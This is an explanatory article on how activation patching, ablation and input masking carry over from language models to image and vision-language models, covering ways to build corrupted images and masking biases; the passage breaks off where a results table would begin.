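# Adapting language-model interpretability methods to image inputs

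## How patching experiments work, and what changes when the input is an image

Mechanistic interpretability research aims to explain a trained neural network's outputs by the internal parts that produce them. Most of its current methods come from work on language models, which predict how a text continues. Many vision models now use the same transformer architecture as language models, so researchers have applied these methods to images. Some steps work unchanged, but others depend on properties of text that images lack. A language model receives symbols from a fixed list and outputs a score for every symbol on that list, whereas an image model receives a grid of colour values and may output a class or only a vector.

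Many of these methods build on activation patching. An activation is any value that a network computes between input and output. The researcher saves an activation from a run on one input, copies it into a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. In vision research, a "patch" is a square piece of the image, which is unrelated to activation patching, so calling it an "image patch" helps avoid confusion.

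### Three runs on two prompts

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves the activations of the components under study. These are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, or MLPs, small networks that process each position separately.
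2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched run's output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation probably carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring this movement by the logit difference, which here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" before softmax turns scores into probabilities. They rescale it so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. Repeating the patched run for each component shows where the information is.

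The two prompts differ only slightly because patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between them. The choice of difference therefore determines what the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) vary the Colosseum prompt in several ways. Swapping in the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark, and swapping in an Italian translation locates those that process the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that select which attribute of the landmark to report. Patching doesn't find components that do the same work on both prompts, such as those that mark the sentence as a statement about a place.

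The best-known result of this kind of work explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. A set of components like this, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

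Copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the original direction, clean into corrupted, denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and the results can differ sharply. Suppose component C produces the right output only when A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C, while noising finds all three. If either A or B is enough, the pattern reverses, because corrupting A alone does nothing while B still supplies the right signal. Denoising is then the better tool. Real models contain both arrangements. GPT-2 small has an example of the second, in which some "backup" heads take over when a researcher disables the heads that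 normally perform the task.

Denoising can also mislead because an activation from a late layer of the clean run already reflects clean values in every earlier layer. Restoring that activation can bring back the whole behaviour even though the earlier components were essential to computing it.

### Ablation: removing a component's contribution

A researcher who has no matched second input can still remove what a component contributes and see what breaks. This is ablation, and its three common forms differ in what replaces the activation:

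- Zero ablation replaces it with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the value it takes on another input.

The term "resample ablation" is used in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda use it as a synonym for noising, with a deliberately chosen corrupted prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use it only when the replacement input is drawn at random from the same task, and call the version with a matched input counterfactual ablation. The distinction matters because a random input changes many things at once, while a matched input changes few.

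All three methods can do more than remove information. Zero is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and doesn't necessarily represent missing information. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information the model needed, from spoofing, the harm done by the replacement value itself. That value may resemble evidence for some other input or be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. To estimate the share of each kind of damage, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts performance least. For the median component on the John-and-Mary task, that constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. All four methods delete the same information about the input, so most of the damage from zero ablation in that case was spoofing.

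### What the recipe takes for granted

The language experiment relies on four properties of text models that are easy to overlook.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Swapping one token for another produces another ordinary sentence, so the input to the corrupted run stays similar to the model's training data.

Token positions need to match between the two runs. Zhang and Nanda replace key tokens only with others of equal length, and Li and Janson note that matched-input ablation on text depends heavily on this parallelism. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) apply the rule strictly in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, a study of models that take both images and text. For their token-by-token experiments, they keep a pair of prompts only if the processed sequences have the same length and differ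 at exactly one position.

In most language models, attention lets each position take in information only from earlier positions, so everything before the changed token is identical in both runs. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues skip those positions.

Finally, the model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, including "Paris" and "Rome", so the logit difference between them is easy to define.

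### From pixels to a class

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. ViT processes pieces of an image as a language model processes words, with as few changes to the transformer as possible.

The model first cuts the image into a grid of non-overlapping squares. An image of height H and width W, cut into squares P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² image patches. For the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, N is 49 when P = 32 and 196 when P = 16. A 16-pixel square in three colour channels holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model flattens these into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix, the linear projection. The result is a patch token, a vector that also has 768 entries in the "Base" size of the model.

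The model places one extra vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), before the patch tokens, making the sequence 50 or 197 tokens long. The CLS token starts out the same for every image. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token, because the attention layers would otherwise have no information about where each patch came from. Before training, these embeddings contain nothing about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn it from data.

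The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model. Each layer does two things to the tokens z:

z′ = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′))

Norm rescales each vector. Attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from all tokens, and the MLP then processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's existing vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a classifier computes the class scores from the CLS token alone. A model trained on the standard ImageNet classes produces 1,000 scores.

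A vision transformer (ViT) has attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream, so the copying step works as it does in text. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a March 2024 post by Joseph and Neel Nanda, replacing the output of a single attention head at the CLS token changed a ViT's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. Overwriting the patch tokens after the last attention step cannot change the prediction, because the architecture gives them no route to the classifier from there.

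A convolutional network, the older design, has neither tokens nor attention heads. It slides small learned filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, usually on increasingly coarse grids, until the network averages over locations and computes class scores. Each value in an early map depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and shifting the input shifts the map correspondingly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that this locality is built into every layer of a convolutional network, while attention in a ViT is global from the first layer. The natural units for patching are locations in a map or whole channels, where a channel is the map produced by one filter.

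### The same three runs on images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran a full patching experiment on a ViT with 32-pixel image patches that they had fine-tuned to count objects. The model output 2 for the clean image, which contained a square and a rectangle, and 1 for the corrupted image, which lacked the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's patch tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run changed the answer to 2 only in early layers, while copying the CLS token did so only in the final layers.

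Surprisingly, copying the square's token from the two-object run in the middle layers also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in the same place in both images. By then, the token carried some information about the whole scene. Tests on 20 image pairs showed that the pattern was general.

The experiment was this clean because Huang and Chang designed the images so that every object lined up with the grid and every image patch was either completely black or completely empty. Photographs aren't this regular. Two images of the same size always yield the same number of tokens, so the length problem with text doesn't arise, but tokens at the same position can represent unrelated content, as when a dog stands on the left in one photograph and on the right in the other.

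### Where image models disturb the experiment

Joseph's post lists the main differences between text and vision models. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for patching experiments, adds to the list. Each difference interferes with a particular step of patching.

The corrupted run is harder to create when the input is continuous. There is no fixed list of substitutes for pixels, so the researcher must add noise, paint something out or generate a new image. It is also hard to confine an edit to one region. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built 60 image pairs around localized changes, but generative editing altered pixels outside the intended region in all but 14.

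Bidirectional attention complicates the choice of where to intervene. After a single attention layer, a change in one image patch can reach every token, whereas in a language model it can spread only to later positions. No set of positions is therefore safe to skip when the input is an image. (Joseph and colleagues describe both vision and language transformers as "decoder-only", but the original ViT is an encoder, with no left-to-right restriction.)

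Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this spread in a ViT and in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They paired images containing a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird, with matched images without it. They then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched image, one layer at a time. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's influence on the prediction. The replacement lost most of its effect at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the network, depending on the model and dataset. In about 80% to 88% of cases, the cue's trace had begun to spread beyond its original location before then. ResNet-50 showed the same order of events, so attention is not the only cause of the spread; stacked filters also carry information across the image, but more gradually.

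A standard ViT classifier makes one prediction for the whole image, from the CLS token, which limits what a patching experiment can test. A language model makes a prediction at every position, and rewording the prompt changes which fact it must supply. Heimersheim and Nanda could switch from asking for a city to asking for a country, but a classifier has only its fixed set of classes.

Results are harder to interpret for images because images have no standard dictionary. Researchers can name what they find inside a language model using its vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, but Joseph points out that a yellow image patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The ImageNet classes serve as a makeshift dictionary, but they can produce odd labels. In one of Joseph's images, a ViT labelled children as "abaya", a kind of robe. It is also less obvious which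 wrong answer to use in the logit difference.

Image patch size is an extra choice, and it sets the experiment's resolution and how much compute it needs. Patching every token at every layer of a 12-layer ViT takes 600 runs with 32-pixel squares and 2,364 with 16-pixel squares. Larger squares need fewer runs but are more likely to mix an object with its background in one token.

Some training objectives can leave an image model without a ready-made output score for patching experiments. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and it outputs a vector to compare with the vectors of texts. DINO learns from unlabelled images and has no classes. For such models, the researcher has to construct a score before testing whether a patch restores it. Models that answer questions about images do have a vocabulary, but their inputs are harder to handle. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination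 in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers four model families in which visual information enters the network by different routes, and each family needed a separate adapter.

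## Making the corrupted image

Pixels have no ready-made substitutes, so researchers have made corrupted images by adding noise to the original, editing or mirroring it, writing words across it, or using a different photograph. The choice matters because the same intervention on the same model can support opposite conclusions when only the corrupted image changes.

### What the second image has to do

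A good corrupted image meets four requirements:

- It changes the model's answer. Otherwise patching has nothing to restore.
- It alters one property of the scene, so that the researcher knows what the restored information was about.
- It stays in distribution, meaning that it resembles the images the model met in training. A model may process a strange image in a strange way.
- It keeps the rest of the scene in place, so that a given patch token covers the same content in both runs.

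Replacing a word with another of the same length usually meets all four requirements, but with images the requirements tend to conflict. A second photograph looks natural but shows everything in different positions, while an edited copy of the original keeps everything in place but may look artificial.

As with text, even a perfect pair reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a zebra standing on grass. Here are four possible corrupted versions:

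| Corrupted image | What differs | Question for the patching experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A horse in the same pose on the same grass | The species | Which components distinguish a zebra from a horse? |
| The same grass with the zebra painted out | The presence of the animal | Which components carry any evidence of the animal? |
| The same zebra on a city street | The background | Which components use the surroundings to recognise a zebra? |
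| The same zebra with the word "piano" written across it | The written word | Which components let text compete with the picture? |

A component that responds to any four-legged animal could have a large effect with the second version and none with the first. A component that responds only to grass might have an effect only with the third. The third version may also fail the first requirement, since a good classifier might still answer "zebra" for a zebra on a city street. No single one of the four experiments is enough to explain how the model recognises zebras.

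### Noise on the image embeddings

The first attempts added noise, a technique borrowed from language models, to avoid having to find a second image. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) applied this technique to BLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. BLIP's image encoder turns the picture into 577 embeddings. A question encoder combines these with the words of the question through cross-attention, in which text tokens take in information from the image. A decoder then produces the answer.

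Palit and colleagues used questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly. It answered 26% of location questions correctly and 3% of counting questions, the latter partly because it wrote numbers as digits where the dataset expected words. To corrupt an image, they made one random draw from a normal distribution centred on 1 and multiplied all 577 embeddings by it. They then restored clean activations in the question encoder and the decoder, for a single token at a single layer each time.

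Unlike word replacement, this method requires choosing a noise strength. If the noise is too weak, the answer barely changes and restoring it is trivial. If it is too strong, no single activation can restore the answer. Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 examples and settled on 5. They noted that the role of noise strength was unclear, since stronger noise didn't always reduce performance further.

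Only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three decoder layers had much effect. Palit and colleagues offered two explanations: BLIP might process vision and language separately until the end, or the final layers might override earlier ones that still mattered a little. The second is plausible because cross-attention can bring the corrupted image back in after the restored layer. A third possibility is that the noise itself produced the pattern. Multiplying every embedding by the same random draw distorts the whole image without removing any particular fact about it, such as the animal's colour.

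### The evidence against noise in language models

Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption in language models. One version of each experiment added strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other replaced those words with similar ones. The two versions often gave different results. When the researchers looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 but word replacement did not. Across settings, the highest value under noise was two to five times the highest value under word replacement.

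They found a possible reason in the John-and-Mary task, where certain attention heads copy the correct name into the answer. On normal prompts, these heads directed an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a word replacement, they behaved the same way with the roles of the two names swapped. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them brought back the full logit difference after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). So noise seems to have both removed the information and disrupted the mechanism that would have used it.

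Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They raise the possibility that the noise results are illusory but say they aren't claiming this. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peak. They advise replacing words whenever possible and considering noise when no suitable replacement exists. Images seemed to have no suitable replacement until someone found a visual equivalent of replacing a word.

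The choice of which word to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second mention of John missed most of the name-copying heads, while corrupting the first mention and Mary's name found all three with almost every technique. The choice presumably matters for images too, where a researcher has far more options for what to alter.

### Pairs of photographs

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) proposed such an equivalent, called semantic image pairs. Each pair consists of two photographs, taken from a labelled dataset, whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass.

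They drew pairs from three datasets:

- SVO-Probes has over 48,000 image–sentence pairs, which differ in exactly one of subject, verb and object.
- MIT-States has about 53,000 images of objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings.
- FER-2013 has 35,887 small greyscale photographs of faces, labelled with seven emotions.

Golovanevsky and colleagues studied BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA has no separate cross-attention and feeds image and text tokens into one language model. Each image came with a question offering two answers, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" To corrupt the text, the researchers replaced the two answer options with options of the same token length from another example.

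Each task used 500 examples, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. This filter removed a lot of data, since BLIP's overall accuracy was 66.1% on faces, 44.6% on MIT-States and only 16.1% on SVO-Probes. LLaVA scored 79.3%, 67.8% and 40.9% on the same tasks. The scoring was strict, with a wrong capital letter or verb ending counted as an error, but the BLIP results for SVO-Probes still come from the minority of questions it answered correctly.

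The main comparison used three kinds of corrupted image for the SVO-Probes questions: the matching photograph from the dataset, a version of the clean photograph edited with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Gaussian noise. The photographs and the edits gave very similar patterns, with large effects from the MLPs in the early and middle layers. With noise, only the last layer appeared important, as Palit and colleagues had also found. LLaVA showed the same contrast between photographs and noise.

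This makes it unlikely that BLIP ignores the image until its final layer, but it is weaker evidence that the image pairs give correct results. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that middle layers are also important in language models, and that the image pairs gave patterns similar to those from word replacement. But nobody knows the true mechanism in BLIP, so agreement with expectations from text can't show that the results are correct. The edits are also not a fully independent check, because they were meant to make the same change of subject, verb or object as the photographs.

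Their results for single attention heads depended on whether they corrupted the text or the image. One BLIP head, in the first layer, had a large effect in all three tasks when they corrupted the text but no significant effect when they corrupted the image, so they would have missed it using image pairs alone. A head in the sixth layer was important only when they corrupted the image. A third head, in the fourth layer, was important in both cases, and its attention linked words to the matching parts of the picture.

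### The same intervention with pairs and with noise

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The paper examines how visual information reaches the final token, where the model produces its answer. The information could come directly from the patch tokens, or it could pass through the question's tokens first.

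To find out, they overwrote the question's tokens at every layer with activations from a run on another image. When the receiving run had a photograph of a different object, the model still named the object in that photograph in 59 of 61 pairs. When the receiving run had an image of random pixels, the model named the object in the source photograph for 81.9% of photographs. With simple drawn shapes, it named the source shape 0% of the time when the receiving run had a different shape and 100% of the time when it had random pixels.

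A researcher with only the paired images would conclude that the question's tokens play no part in recognising objects. One with only the noise image would conclude that they carry nearly everything. The explanation that Salazar and colleagues give is that a second photograph supplies competing evidence through the patch tokens, and the model follows it. Random pixels supply none, so the model falls back on what the question's tokens hold. Noise therefore shows what the model can do when the usual route is empty. The pair shows which route wins when both are available, which is closer to normal operation. (Plain black and white images gave much the same result as random pixels.)

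### Do mismatched backgrounds matter?

Two photographs with matching labels can still differ in lighting, camera angle, background and the position of the object. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept these differences. They argue that vision transformers recognise objects regardless of context, so only the labelled content needs controlling, and they cite *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023).

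That source gives the claim little support. Vilas and colleagues applied a ViT's classifier to the individual patch tokens in the last layer and measured how often the correct class ranked first. For tokens that covered the object, this happened 71.9% of the time, but the figure fell to 44.7% when they removed the background tokens from the input. Removing the object's tokens likewise cut the figure for background tokens from 56.2% to 38.7%. Removing tokens is a harsher change than swapping one meadow for another, so these numbers probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mismatch. Still, the background does help shape the activations that a patching experiment copies.

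*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) tested whole predictions by cutting out objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Classifiers did worse when the background was unusual for the class. Across ten standard models, accuracy was also 18% to 24% lower, in relative terms, when a shrunken object appeared away from the centre. Wang and Lu's experiments with misleading cues, such as the scenery behind a bird, also suggest that predictions depend on more than the object itself.

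Even when a model gives the same answer on two backgrounds, many of its internal activations can differ, and patching measures the effects of those activations. Averaging over hundreds of pairs should cancel background differences unrelated to the answer, but it won't cancel systematic ones. If the goats in a dataset mostly stand on hillsides and the puppies mostly lie on carpets, components that respond to hillsides will seem to help recognise goats.

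The BLIP results are probably only slightly damaged because Golovanevsky and colleagues patched the question tokens, which correspond across the two runs regardless of the photographs. Image tokens from two unrelated photographs don't correspond, so copying them one by one would be much harder to interpret. The face dataset is the safest of the three in this respect because its images contain little besides a face.

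### Editing the original photograph

Editing the clean image solves most of the alignment problem. For their Stable Diffusion version, Golovanevsky and colleagues marked a region of the photograph and had the model refill it to match a short description with one element changed. In one case, a man sitting on sand became a man sitting on a chair.

Some of the edits added artefacts such as extra fingers, and some drifted away from the original scene. Simple words worked better than less common ones. For example, "grass" gave closer matches than "meadow". An artefact is a second difference between the images, and patching can't separate its effect from that of the intended difference. Edits can also leak beyond the region they target, as most of the edits by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did. Comparing the two images pixel by pixel catches leaks, but someone still has to check for artefacts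 by eye.

Removing an object is easier to automate than replacing it. Nauen and colleagues did this for the whole of ImageNet. Their aim was to create training images, but the intermediate products include what patching needs, a copy of each photograph without its main object. The procedure has four steps:

1. A segmentation model finds the object from a text prompt that contains the class name and a broader category, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse". Broader prompts give up to three candidate outlines per image.
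2. An inpainting model removes the outlined region and fills it with plausible background.
3. Six trained classifiers help to choose the best candidate.
4. A filter discards backgrounds in which the fill covers 80% or more of the image, because those tend to look synthetic. This removes about 10% of them.

The score in the third step is

score = log(P_object) + log(1 − P_background) + 2 log(1 − |s − 0.1|)

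P_object is the average probability that the classifiers assign to the correct class when given only the cut-out object on grey. P_background is the same average for the filled background. A candidate therefore scores higher when the classifiers can recognise the object by itself but can't infer it from the filled background. The last term favours objects whose size s, relative to the background, is near 0.1.

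The outlines are good but imperfect. On average, 91% of an outline's area fell inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object. The chosen outline is only the highest-scoring of the available candidates, so it may miss clues to the class, such as a shadow or a hoof, which then remain in the corrupted image.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used these filled backgrounds as corrupted images when searching for circuits in vision transformers. They took 128 correctly classified photographs per class and paired each with its version without the object. They kept the background the same in both images so that connections carrying only background information would contribute nothing. The search should then select the connections that process the object.

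However, this design can't reveal a model's reliance on the background. If a classifier recognises zebras largely by the savanna around them, comparing the pair won't show it. The cut-outs from Nauen and colleagues would allow the opposite experiment, with the same zebra on two backgrounds. The object and background are also less cleanly separated inside the network than in the pixels, because attention soon carries information about the object into background tokens.

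Removing the object also changes more than one property. Replacing the zebra with a horse isolates what distinguishes the two species, whereas replacing it with an empty field removes the stripes, the legs, the outline and the presence of any animal, so patching will find components for all of these together. A classifier must also output one of its classes even for an empty field, so its output there may be rather arbitrary.

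### Mirrored photographs and drawn shapes

For questions about left and right, the simplest corrupted image is a mirror image. Salazar and colleagues flipped photographs horizontally and swapped the answers, so a dog to the left of a cat was now to its right. They kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly. This left 959 pairs for questions about two objects and 1,770 for questions about where a single object was.

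A flip adds no artefacts and keeps every colour, texture and object. Most scenes look just as natural in reverse, although writing doesn't. However, a flip moves everything off the centre line to another patch token, so the two images are no longer aligned. Salazar and colleagues avoided this problem by copying all the image tokens at once, but a flip is poorly suited to testing single locations. It is also no use for studying how a classifier recognises a zebra, because it doesn't change the correct label.

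Drawn images give the most control. Salazar and colleagues placed coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid and changed only the shape, only its position, or only its relation to a second shape. Such pairs meet all the requirements except, perhaps, resemblance to the training data. (Huang and Chang's counting images work in a similar way.)

A mechanism found with drawn shapes needs to be checked on photographs, because it may not hold there. When asked where a single object was, Qwen3-VL-4B took the answer directly from the patch tokens for every drawn image, but with photographs the answer followed the question's tokens 89.9% of the time. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene may force the model to find the right object first.

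### Words written on the image

Models like CLIP can confuse what an image shows with what is written on it. A photograph of a dog with the word "piano" across it may match the caption for a piano. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and the photographs with and without the word form a natural pair.

Żukowska and colleagues used such pairs to study OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They treated the image with the word as the clean input and the untouched photograph as the corrupted one, because the "clean" input in a patching experiment is the one that produces the behaviour under study, in this case the mistake. Copying activations from the run with the word into the run without it shows which activations are enough to cause the error.

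The attacks used large text, small text and text on a border around the picture, and the pairs were built from 13 words that worked well as attacks. Choosing effective words was necessary because a pair is useless if the model's answer doesn't change, and on average across attacks, the written word became the top answer only about 39% of the time.

An overlay leaves most of the photograph exactly in place, which makes it one of the better-aligned constructions. But the letters hide part of the scene and add sharp edges, and a border changes the frame, so components that respond to any writing at all will show an effect. Comparing two overlays of similar size, one with "piano" and one with a harmless word, would cancel much of this and isolate the effect of the word's meaning.

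### Adversarial and blurred images

An algorithm makes an adversarial image by changing the original in ways that are too small for people to notice but are chosen to make the model fail. At first, this seems like an ideal corrupted image, because the model's answer changes completely while every object stays in exactly the same place.

Rathi and Yu tried this with GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, in a Stanford student project titled *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?* They altered 256 ImageNet photographs so that the network assigned each to a randomly chosen wrong class. For example, it classified an altered photograph of a sombrero as a magnetic compass with 100% confidence. They then restored one filter at a time from the clean run to find the one that did most to bring back the right answer.

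For 254 of the 256 images, that filter was in the 32nd convolutional layer or later. On average, it recovered about a fifth of the logit difference. The filter varied between images, with 184 different filters across the 256. Even when Rathi and Yu used a single photograph with 256 different target classes, they found 54 different filters.

They conclude that GoogLeNet processes the clean and altered images similarly in its early layers and differently only later. They may be right, but restoring a single early filter leaves the disturbance in all the others in its layer, so a small effect there doesn't show that the early layers are unaffected. A bigger problem is that the two images differ in no property a person could name, and the algorithm built the difference from the network's own gradients. Researchers can learn from the experiment how an attack works on one image, but little about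 how the network normally recognises a sombrero.

There is little evidence on how well blurring and sharpening work for patching, though they might look like gentler alternatives. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared a ViT's internal activations on original, blurred and noisy photographs, and also used the altered images to train the model. But they copied no activations between runs, and they mention sharpening only as an example of a disturbance.

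In their experiments, the model classified 64.9% of blurred test images correctly before any extra training, which suggests that a blur of that kind usually wouldn't change the answer. A stronger blur would, but it would degrade the zebra, the grass and everything else in the picture.

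## Masking the image compared with ablating activations

Ablation and input masking both remove something and measure how far the prediction moves, and neither needs a second image. Their results are easy to confuse, but ablation measures the effect of removing a component's contribution inside the model, while masking measures the effect of hiding part of the photograph.

In a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms, masking the owner tests whether the model needs that region to recognise the dog. Ablating an attention head tests whether the model uses that head, wherever in the image its information came from. The prediction may depend heavily on the dog's face even though no single head is essential, because several heads pass on information about the face. A head may also matter on every image because later layers rely on a constant that it adds.

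### Ways to hide part of an image

The simplest method is to paint over the region. In a vision transformer, a black square passes through the linear projection like any other image patch and becomes a token with the usual position embedding. Other tokens then attend to it, so the model still receives the information that this part of the image is black. In a convolutional network, the filters also respond to the edges of the square.

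A grey fill, usually the average colour of the training images, is less extreme but still leaves a flat shape with sharp edges. Softer fills hide less of the image. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each region with its own average colour concealed less from a classifier than using one colour everywhere. It concealed even less as the regions got smaller, because small regions are often nearly uniform already. Blurring also leaves the broad shapes and colours in place.

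A transformer offers a cleaner option, called token dropping:

1. The model cuts up the whole image and turns every image patch into a token.
2. It adds the position embeddings.
3. The researcher deletes the tokens that cover the hidden region.
4. The attention layers process the remaining tokens, which keep their original position embeddings.

This works because attention accepts any number of tokens. Hiding half of a 196-patch image leaves 98 patch tokens and the CLS token.

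Attention masking keeps the full sequence but sets every attention score towards a hidden token to minus infinity before softmax, so that token receives zero attention weight. Masking in every layer gives the same prediction as dropping the tokens. If masking starts at a later layer, the result differs because the visible tokens already contain information from the hidden ones.

Neither method removes an object perfectly. Each token covers a whole square of the image, so hiding an irregular object usually removes some of its surroundings too. The remaining position embeddings also show which positions are missing, so the model could in principle still infer the outline of the hidden region.

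### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how much the fill itself distorts a masking result, an effect they called missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed 16-pixel squares a few at a time, either in random order or in order of importance on a ResNet-50 saliency map. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

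Blacking out half of each image at random made ResNet-50's predictions bunch into a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", but ViT-S's predictions stayed spread across the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the least important squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, its new answers were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones, while ViT-S's were usually still related.

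The bias also made LIME, a popular explanation method, less reliable. LIME hides random combinations of image regions (1,000 combinations in this study), fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which regions are visible, and uses the model's weights as importance scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours for the hidden regions. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed between colours barely more than random rankings did. They then removed the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the prediction changed. Removing regions in the order of ResNet-50's own LIME ranking changed its prediction no faster than using a random ranking or one made for a different network. For ViT-S, where regions were removed by dropping their tokens, the model's own ranking changed the prediction fastest.

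However, the main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of hiding parts of the image. An additional experiment separates the two. ViT-S with black squares was already much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further, so token dropping accounts for only part of the difference.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using matched training. When they damaged 96 of the 196 image patches with ordinary corruptions, ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2% of the images it had previously got right, and DeiT-small misclassified 7.4%. DeiT-small's attention maps gave less weight to the damaged patches. But when an algorithm designed a single patch to cause errors, the patch attracted DeiT-small's attention, and the model failed on 61.5% of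 images, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50.

The bias also depends on training. Jain and colleagues largely removed it from ResNet-50 by retraining the network with half of the squares blacked out. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 trained with modern data augmentation, which includes grey squares, was also far more robust to masking. The original contrast therefore applies to convolutional networks trained without these methods, and may not hold for current ones.

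Nor are transformers immune. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, masked medical images with black squares and found that ViT-B/16 shifted towards "healthy" on brain scans, even when the tumour was still visible. They measured the shift as

bias = D_KL(P_masked ‖ P_clean)

Here P_masked and P_clean are how often the model predicts each class on masked and whole images, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match. To reduce the bias without changing the model, they trained a linear correction of its class scores so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matched the original prediction on the whole one. This often worked better than retraining the model or using attention masking.

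The correction takes little compute, but it has a drawback for interpretability. Hiding a tumour should push the prediction towards "healthy", yet both the bias measure and the correction treat that change as an error. Sridhar and colleagues still saw the shift when they left the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked, so some of it is bias. Even so, a model trained to give its original answer despite the mask may make the hidden region look less important than it was.

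### Masking a convolutional network layer by layer

A convolutional network can't drop tokens, because its filters need a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's alternative, layer masking, carries a map of the visible area through the network alongside the activations. At each convolutional layer it works as follows:

1. Just inside the hidden region, it fills a border as wide as the filter with averages of neighbouring visible values.
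2. It applies the filter.
3. It marks an output location as visible if at least one visible input location contributed to it.
4. It discards the values at all other locations before the next layer.

At the end, the network averages only over visible locations. The border prevents the sharp jump to zero that would otherwise activate edge-detecting filters. The visible area grows with each layer, so small holes in it eventually close, but hidden pixels never influence the result.

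Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the method on ResNet-50 by removing 16-pixel squares and plotting accuracy against the fraction removed. The table gives the area under that curve, which is larger when accuracy falls more slowly.

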